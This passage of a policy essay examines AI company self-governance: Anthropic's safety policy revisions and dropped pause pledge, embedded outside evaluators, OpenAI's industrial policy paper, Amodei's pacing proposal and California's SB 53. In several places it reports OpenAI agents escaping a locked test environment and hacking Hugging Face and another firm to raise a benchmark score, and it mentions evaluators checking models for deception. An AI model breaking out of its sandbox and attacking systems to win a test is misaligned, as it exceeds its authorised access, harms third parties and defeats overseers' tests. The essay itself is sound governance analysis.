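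A breach of a constitution is also harder to define. A model may misbehave even though its developer trained it in good faith, or the developer may secretly train it on something that contradicts the published text. Only the second is a broken promise, but the two look much the same from outside. To prepare for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for problems, including training that departs from the constitution, and publish noteworthy findings subject to outside review. This would help outsiders distinguish the two cases.

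### The pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures.

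Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates its plans for itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Many of its plans are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but the company will publicly grade its progress on them and try not to lower a goal just because it failed to meet it.

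An appendix on competitors still contains two promises by Anthropic to delay. Under the first, Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Under the second, Anthropic will delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained that risk. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

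These conditions do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and its competitors would not all be careful, so neither promise would apply. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this does not commit it to pausing.

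Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem, a version of the objection that waiting gives careless rivals the lead. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that a careful developer that stopped alone would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

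This is a serious argument, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to stop was always going to be hardest to keep when others carried on. Withdrawing it early was more honest than breaking it during an emergency. Even so, Anthropic kept the pledge only until it expected to find it inconvenient.

The argument also depends on a judgement that staying at the frontier does more good than harm, and the people making that judgement own shares. Anthropic has added a real check where the temptation to go ahead is greatest. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers impose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report.

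The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. Whether Anthropic broke its word depends on whether the commitment included the right to amend the policy, which the company had always reserved and its board could exercise. People who took the pledge as a reason to join the company, or to put off regulating it, might reply that nobody had told them about the amendment clause.

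### Who decides when a promise applies

Both promises to delay depend on Anthropic having concluded that a model is "highly capable". One test for this is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is automating the research. Anthropic compares the speed with the rate it would expect and with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. In July 2026 it clarified that progress that is constant or slowing overall would not pass the test, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

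A few months later METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. METR's measure differs from the one in the policy's threshold. For example, its baseline was only a year old and may already have included a good deal of help from AI. But METR's findings are close enough to the threshold that someone should decide whether Anthropic has crossed it, and under the policy Anthropic makes that decision.

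### The delays of 2026

Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

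None of the surviving promises seems to have required the delay. Amodei presented it as a voluntary step, which the policy lets the company take whenever it likes. Nobody could have accused the company of a breach if it had started training in November as planned. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that anyone could build AI safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why the company would notice in time.

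Outsiders also had little way to check that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The company decides when its safety work is good enough for training to begin, and which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait for new models.

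The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something. It is a little odd that the public has to rely on securities law to believe a safety announcement, but the company's own policy gives the public no way to hold it to account like the one investors have under securities law.

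It's hard to tell how much the delay cost. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors may not have seen the delay as a great sacrifice. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026, but it made a more visible sacrifice by holding back a product. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that on 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. If that account is right, the company acted on staff objections to a product it was preparing to sell. Outsiders know the outcome and the general reason, but not who made the decision, whether anyone argued against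 it, or whether the Preparedness Framework required it. If the framework's 2025 version still applied, the decision was up to the chief executive or his delegate, who could also have released the model unless the board stopped him.

### Whether companies keep their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023, counting only what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Outsiders could not confirm that those eleven had kept their promise, though some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

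The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, independent reviewers graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both got the top overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The reviewers applied their own standards, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a low grade.

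Transparency seems to have declined. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added new companies and changed some of the indicators, which made the test harder.

None of these methods deals well with a company that withdraws a promise. After February 2026, a study of whether Anthropic was complying with its current policy would have had no general pause pledge to check.

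### A firm that never breaks a promise

A company that can change its own safety policy can remove a safeguard without violating the policy. For example, a company that has kept all its safety commitments might require two outside reviews before it releases any model that could help someone make a pathogen. If the board deletes that rule on Tuesday evening, the company can publish the new policy and release the model on Wednesday morning with no outside review. An auditor would still have to report that the company had kept every commitment.

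Monday's rule had some value because it bound the staff. A manager under pressure to ship the model could not ignore it, and the people who wanted it gone had to go to the board and leave a public record. But it did not bind the company, because the people it was meant to restrain could remove it as soon as it got in their way.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in May 2025. On 14 May, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third level of security had to withstand. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the third-level protections. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the main danger at that level was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick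 that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. That reasoning may well be sound, but anyone who checked compliance on 22 May was using a standard that Anthropic had relaxed eight days earlier.

Legislatures can rewrite their own rules too, but they usually have to debate a repeal in public, opponents can vote against it, and voters can remove the majority afterwards. An AI company could copy some of these checks by giving 90 days' notice of changes, or by requiring the consent of a body it cannot dismiss.

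Anthropic can fairly reply that rigid rules become outdated. Its early policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months, and the company found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A sensible compromise would impose a 90-day wait on changes that weaken oversight but not on those that strengthen it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and nobody would have gained from delaying that change. In July it stopped guaranteeing all regular-clearance staff access to the fully unredacted reports, and guaranteed it to at least 200 employees instead. It had a security reason, but the change reduced the number of people able to spot a misleading omission, and it could probably have waited until October.

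### The people who could refuse

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main internal check. It has five trustees, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that they can elect and remove a majority of the board. This gives the Trust indirect power over the safety policy. The board only has to consult the trustees about an amendment, but the trustees could replace the directors who passed it.

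The founders control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. After that transition, the founders' share disappears and, on thezvi's reading, the Trust runs Anthropic. He doubts that the Trust would be much use as a safety body. On his reading, AI that improves AI is also the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, trustees who wanted to stop that work would have to oppose something the company has told its investors it must do.

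OpenAI's arrangement gives public officials some power over the company. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who are elected and supervise charities in their states, let the restructuring proceed on conditions that they can go to court to enforce. For example, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

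OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general comes closer to accountability than anything a company can set up for itself, though it covers how OpenAI runs itself and does not require them to approve its models. The OpenAI Foundation's independence is open to doubt, since its board and the company's had almost the same members when the new structure began. Sam Altman's quick return after the nonprofit's board fired him in 2023 suggests that such a board's formal powers may not count for much in a crisis.

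### How the documents fare on the three tests

The boards and trustees can question and remove executives, so they count as accountability forums in Bovens's sense. The public has no such forum, though Anthropic's outside reviewers come closest. They must have no financial interest in the company and need the Trust's approval, and they can publish their disagreements. But they usually start after the chief executive has approved the report, and they can't block anything. Anthropic guarantees a full review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for one. It also uses separate documents to comply with laws such as California's, so the policy itself remains voluntary.

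The documents are stronger on transparency. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish its evidence, its assessment of the risks, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify them. It must also acknowledge each redaction. Outsiders therefore see much of the company's reasoning, but much less of the internal debate that preceded it. Criticism from staff goes to the board and the Trust with the report, but the company does not have to publish it. If the head of testing asked for another month, the trustees would probably find out without the public knowing.

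Representation is the weakest point of these documents. Abiri extends his criticism of Meta's Oversight Board to model constitutions, which he thinks lack a credible link to any identifiable political community. Anthropic's trustees may take the public's interests more seriously than many elected politicians do, and one might oppose a release with a translator in Lisbon in mind. But the translator did not choose that trustee, and nothing in the policy entitles her to know how the trustee voted.

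## Documents in which companies propose policy for everyone

AI companies publish proposals about taxes, working hours, electricity grids and the speed of the whole industry. Unlike Anthropic's safety policy, which binds Anthropic until its board changes it, these proposals bind nobody, including the companies that wrote them. They can still affect policy, because legislators and voters can only choose among options that somebody has proposed.

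### Power over what gets discussed

Agenda-setting power is influence over which options people discuss, as distinct from the power to decide between them. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the classic account in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Many political scientists of the time measured power by who won open disputes. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this missed disputes that never happened because someone had confined public debate to questions that did not threaten their interests.

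A proposal without legal force can still shape the debate because legislators are short of time. A legislator writing a bill about AI and jobs will probably start from an existing list of proposals, and journalists will ask her opponents about the items on it. Someone else has to bring up anything the list leaves out. Once the debate is about how to share the gains from superintelligence (AI that outperforms the smartest people), asking whether to build it can seem off topic.

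Proposing policy is not improper in itself. Unions, churches and charities also try to set the agenda, and a democracy needs proposals to vote on. AI companies are unusual because they know more about their models than anyone else does and can keep building while others discuss their ideas.

### OpenAI's thirteen pages

The most wide-ranging example is *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper by OpenAI's global affairs team. OpenAI released it on 6 April 2026 and invited comments. Its main proposal is a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns to every citizen. The paper also suggests benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, trials of a 32-hour week, subsidised access to AI, and a faster expansion of the electricity grid, with data centres covering their own costs. On safety, it favours model audits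 and incident reporting.

OpenAI's paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to pay for the wealth fund. Altman has been more definite elsewhere. According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, he has suggested that companies above a certain valuation hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. A company worth a trillion dollars would give up $25 billion in shares in the first year. That proposal is specific enough for Congress to vote on, whereas OpenAI's paper commits the company to little more than discussing the funding.

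OpenAI describes its ideas as a starting point for others to "refine, challenge, or choose among through the democratic process". One of the paper's three principles is to "democratize access and agency", which mostly means that people everywhere should be able to use affordable AI. Access alone would not give them a say over AI, but OpenAI also calls for structured public input, so that engineers and executives do not define alignment by themselves.

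OpenAI's announcement opens with the words "As we move toward superintelligence", and the paper is about what that transition will require. Anyone who begins with OpenAI's list therefore skips the biggest choice, which is whether to build such systems at all. Lazar and Pascal wanted the public to decide that first.

OpenAI set up an email inbox, a programme of research grants and a workshop in Washington to gather feedback. Its newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, also invited readers to an online forum with Altman to "help shape what's next". By 9 June more than 400 responses had arrived, and OpenAI closed the inbox. It had promised to welcome and organise feedback, but not to publish it, answer it or revise the paper. In its June update, OpenAI gave the number of responses but did not describe their contents or mention any resulting changes. This is level 1 at most on the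 scale that Ovadya and colleagues use. It is also unclear what decision the responses could have influenced, apart from OpenAI's own lobbying positions.

The grants may have more effect than the inbox. OpenAI offered up to $100,000 in funding and up to $1 million in credits for its models, for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". An economist who thinks the wealth fund is a mistake would have to guess whether a study saying so qualifies. If most of the money goes to people who like the ideas, legislators looking for evidence in a few years will find more about the options OpenAI listed than about others.

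### A policy paper or an advertisement

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the paper is marketing presented as policy. He compares it with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. The bill included outside audits, incident reporting and a public computing cluster, and the paper has counterparts to all three. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to the bill's details, or to a state regulating AI at all. He also argues that OpenAI could start taking structured public input now, without waiting for a government to require it.

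In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026), Paul Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, makes a similar case from OpenAI's lobbying in Europe and Washington. Some of his evidence concerns Microsoft's efforts to keep data about its data centres secret, which is better evidence about Microsoft than about OpenAI. Nemitz also suspects that strict controls would protect rich incumbents from smaller competitors. This is in tension with his support for SB 1047, because audits and safety plans cost money whoever proposes them.

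Nemitz is more convincing on the New Deal, which OpenAI cites as a precedent. Workers and voters won those reforms against fierce resistance from industrialists, and the reforms created binding obligations. OpenAI would encourage employers to try a shorter week without requiring it. Nemitz also lists subjects he could not find in the paper, including antitrust enforcement, data privacy and the power of AI companies themselves. If the worry is agenda-setting, those omissions matter more than the lobbying record, because a reader of the paper would not think to discuss the missing options.

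Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, objects to the scale of the ideas. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as Goldman reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). He means that changes this large need enormous political effort and will not happen on their own. A company can therefore propose them at little risk, look bold, and keep resisting the smaller measures that might pass. Leicht would take the paper more seriously if the industry used its lobbying skills and political money to support it.

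The people who defended the paper mostly did so with reservations. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, has accused OpenAI of intimidating critics, including his own organisation, and objects to its executives' campaign spending. He still told Goldman that the paper was a real improvement on earlier ones and that its ideas on auditing and incident reporting were good. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI the most interested party in the debate, but agreed that governments had fallen behind. She wanted people to take the paper seriously as "an agenda-setting exercise" and to make sure that OpenAI did not also decide the outcome of the debate.

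Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, finds OpenAI's paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything American politicians have produced, and wants them to turn it into policies that serve the general interest. But Soribel Feliz, who advised the US Senate on AI, remembers people already saying all of this at nine sessions in 2023 and 2024. If she is right, Washington already had the ideas and OpenAI drew attention to them, which is a large part of agenda-setting power.

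### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's proposal is narrower than OpenAI's and would require AI companies to give up more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

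In his first step, each leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. In the second step, which he calls "Democratic Coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

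"Democratic" in the second step describes the countries where the companies are based, not how the companies would reach their decisions. Competitors who agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so they would need a government waiver. Amodei thinks regulating every leading American developer would work best. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should meanwhile set voluntary standards together. Any law that follows may well start from those standards.

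Amodei also writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would leave more time for public deliberation. This is a fair point, because democratic procedures are slow. But none of the three steps provides for that deliberation, and the public takes part in them only through its governments. The quoted statement also covers only how AI is used, not how fast companies build it.

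The New Indian Express raises a practical objection to the third step. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one that is answering ordinary questions. This helps explain why the plan puts evaluators first, since only someone inside could tell whether a company was keeping to a speed limit.

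In November, Amodei followed the essay with an outline of legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from entirely taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. thezvi quotes him as adding that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

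### Who picks the evaluators

Altman promised within hours of the September essay that OpenAI would match the evaluator pledge. Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Concerns about trade secrets then complicated the pledge. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cited unnamed sources who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was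 not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

By 15 October Anthropic had agreed to much better terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and its practices. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

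Anthropic has created three tiers of evaluator, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval but have less access than METR. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. They get access to source code, training data and staff, though the extent depends on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the choice of assessors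 but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. A six-week project is not the continuing access that Amodei described, though OpenAI calls these assessments a first phase.

Both companies chose their own evaluators. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company it evaluates. Anthropic's own choices may not meet the last condition. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. If so, it would be hard to call Faculty financially independent, whatever the money is for.

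The same piece claims that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who helped to found that grant-maker, has since joined Anthropic's staff, and his wife, Amodei's sister, is the company's president. This connection is weaker than a contract would be. METR's later finding about how fast Anthropic's models were improving was also awkward for the company, although investors may have liked it.

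Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers over the bank, and the bank doesn't choose them. METR can report that Anthropic has missed one of its own standards or say that the standard is too low, but Anthropic decides whether to raise it.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, see this as a problem for Amodei's third step as well. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), they argue that evaluators whom laboratories engage, and who judge them against the laboratories' own thresholds, "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". They propose a global citizens' assembly as a more credible witness. The early reaction from China supports them. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered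 the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by employees of leading AI companies, had already used the phrase in Amodei's title. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more people signed later. The signatories wanted the tools for a slowdown to exist but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

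Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* praises the open letter's wording because people could sign it while disagreeing about how bad the risks are and when to act. The wording also let the signatories avoid saying who would use the tools. They wrote that "industry, government, and society at large" might need the option to buy time, but not which of the three should decide.

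An employee who signs a letter does not commit her employer, but Fortune (2026) found Amodei himself among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Even so, more than a thousand people signing under their own names are harder to dismiss than one chief executive who is preparing to sell shares, and many of them see the research every day. However, the signatories were self-selected, and the list does not show how many of their colleagues read the letter and declined to sign.

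The letter and the essay had an effect within months. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, advocated steps similar to the first one he proposed, and OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors. But Trump rejected the slowdown. The companies' proposals therefore moved fastest where they required the least from the government, which was on evaluators that the companies select. Limits on pace, which would need a law or at least a waiver, remain proposals.

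### What a conflict of interest proves

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay, and OpenAI sells the technology that its paper would subsidise. Critics cite these financial interests as a reason to reject both documents. The New Indian Express reports that Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. It responds with the economist George Stigler's argument, made decades earlier, that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The American Conservative applies this argument to Amodei, predicting that his rules would stifle new companies and leave a cartel of established ones.

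A policy can benefit both its author and everyone else. If a baker campaigns for hygiene inspections because she expects her rival to fail them, the rival's kitchen may still be filthy, and someone has to inspect it to find out. People can also accuse the author of almost any proposal of self-interest. Leicht suspects OpenAI of wanting no regulation, while The American Conservative suspects Anthropic of wanting too much. Both could be right, but an accusation that people can make against either policy does not help anyone choose between them.

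The parts of a proposal that would hurt its author are more informative about motive. If Amodei wanted regulation mainly as a shield, he would have good reason to ask for a single federal law that overrides state laws and protects compliant companies from lawsuits, but he opposes both provisions. His opposition makes pure self-interest a less complete explanation, though it doesn't refute the cartel argument, because a rich company can afford strict rules and lawsuits better than a start-up can.

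Conflicts of interest matter most when people have to take the author's word for something. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan break the employees' letter into three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. Outsiders can argue about the second and third on their merits. The first depends heavily on what the companies know about their own progress, and they have mixed motives for making that claim, because it appeals to investors but may also lead to regulation. That is a reason to let METR check the claim before anyone relies on it.

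An author's interests can also affect which options a document includes. Someone could examine all twenty of OpenAI's ideas, find them sensible, and still miss antitrust enforcement because it wasn't on the list. Ideas should be judged on their merits, but doing so doesn't reveal what was left out. The only protection against such omissions is for people with other interests to publish their own lists.

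### Proposals and the three tests

Nobody can require OpenAI to defend its paper, and the people who wrote to the inbox had no right to a reply. The evaluator pledge provides more accountability, because METR can question Anthropic's staff and publish its judgement, and Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. But METR examines what Anthropic does, not Amodei's ideas for legislation. Congress is the body that can call him in and question him about those.

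A signed public document is more transparent than a private conversation with a senator, because opponents can read and answer it. The lobbying that accompanies the document is harder to see. The public learned about the October dispute over editorial control because unnamed people talked to Reuters.

In these documents, companies often claim to speak for others. The subtitle of OpenAI's document is "Ideas to keep people first", though Goldman judges that it was written for policymakers in Washington and not for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT. A translator in Lisbon could have emailed OpenAI if she had heard about the inbox before it closed in June. Under Amodei's plan, she would depend on the United States including Portugal among the democratic governments it consults.

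## Legislation and government agreements with companies

Neither Amodei's speed limits nor OpenAI's wealth fund can take effect until a legislature acts. Even a badly drafted statute has some advantages over a company document. Elected legislators debate a statute in public and usually adopt it by recorded vote. When the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46, a voter in Lisbon could look up how the Portuguese members had voted. Officials can enforce the Act against companies that never agreed to it. Those companies can ask a court to rule that the officials have overstepped, and repealing the Act would take another public vote.

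All of this gives a law authority, but it doesn't guarantee that the law is good or that legislators thought of it themselves. California's two attempts to regulate the most advanced AI models show how much people outside the legislature can change a bill before it becomes law.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for an outside audit every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

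The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's cost is a poor measure of its danger, because a small model used in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a large one that answers customers' questions. Californians also elect their governor, so the veto was part of the democratic process. It was effectively final because the legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

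Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report stressed transparency and incident reporting, and within weeks of the final version Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along similar lines, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project and Encode, the group that gave OpenAI's policy paper qualified praise. Sponsors of a California bill usually help draft it and supply its main witnesses. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes, while several business associations opposed it.

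Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law does not ban the release of dangerous models. The law firm Steptoe notes that the law also leaves out the "kill switch" and third-party audits of earlier proposals.

Late amendments weakened the bill further. According to a second California Legislature analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the bill's protection for people who report dangers. They also exempted companies from the ban on misleading statements when a statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

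Another amendment looks more important after the events of 2026. Legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. In the final text, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents apparently injured nobody when they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, so the hack would not fit that category. It might fit another category, which covers models that deceive their developers.

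Legislators also removed risk assessments of internally used models from what developers must disclose publicly. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worried most about the automation of AI research, which a company could do with a model it never releases, so the public learns less about this use of AI than about others.

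### When a company's framework becomes law

Since 1 January 2026, large developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and protect employees who warn of dangers. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's main innovation concerns safety frameworks. A large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. Because the developer must implement the framework, following it is a legal duty. If the company ignores its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the publicity would probably hurt more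 than the fine.

In SB 53, the legislature required the frameworks to address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legislature also chose the subjects that a framework must cover, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and securing model weights. But according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework explains how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates these risks. The company therefore still decides which capabilities are too dangerous, which safeguards are good enough, and whether anything would make it stop. SB 53 does not limit the pace of development or rule out any purpose.

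This approach can penalise the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises to halt training if a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and another promises to "evaluate appropriate mitigations". If both companies' models gain that ability and both continue training, only the first company has broken its framework. Its lawyers might well have advised against making the promise. Publishing the frameworks encourages companies to make stronger promises, because journalists, recruits and investors can compare them, but it is unclear which pressure is stronger.

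SB 53 also only partly addresses the risk that a company deletes a safeguard the day before releasing a model. The company must publish any material change, and a justification for it, within 30 days. This makes it harder to change the rules quietly, but outsiders might not learn of the deletion until a few weeks after the release, and the law gives nobody a way to prevent it.

SB 53 still has value. California had never regulated frontier models and knew little about which rules would work, and legislators will learn more from the incident reports and published frameworks. That inexperience would be a poor reason to defer to companies permanently. Newsom offered the law as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

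### California sues OpenAI

In November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's elected attorney general, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He called the attack one of 80 known incidents.

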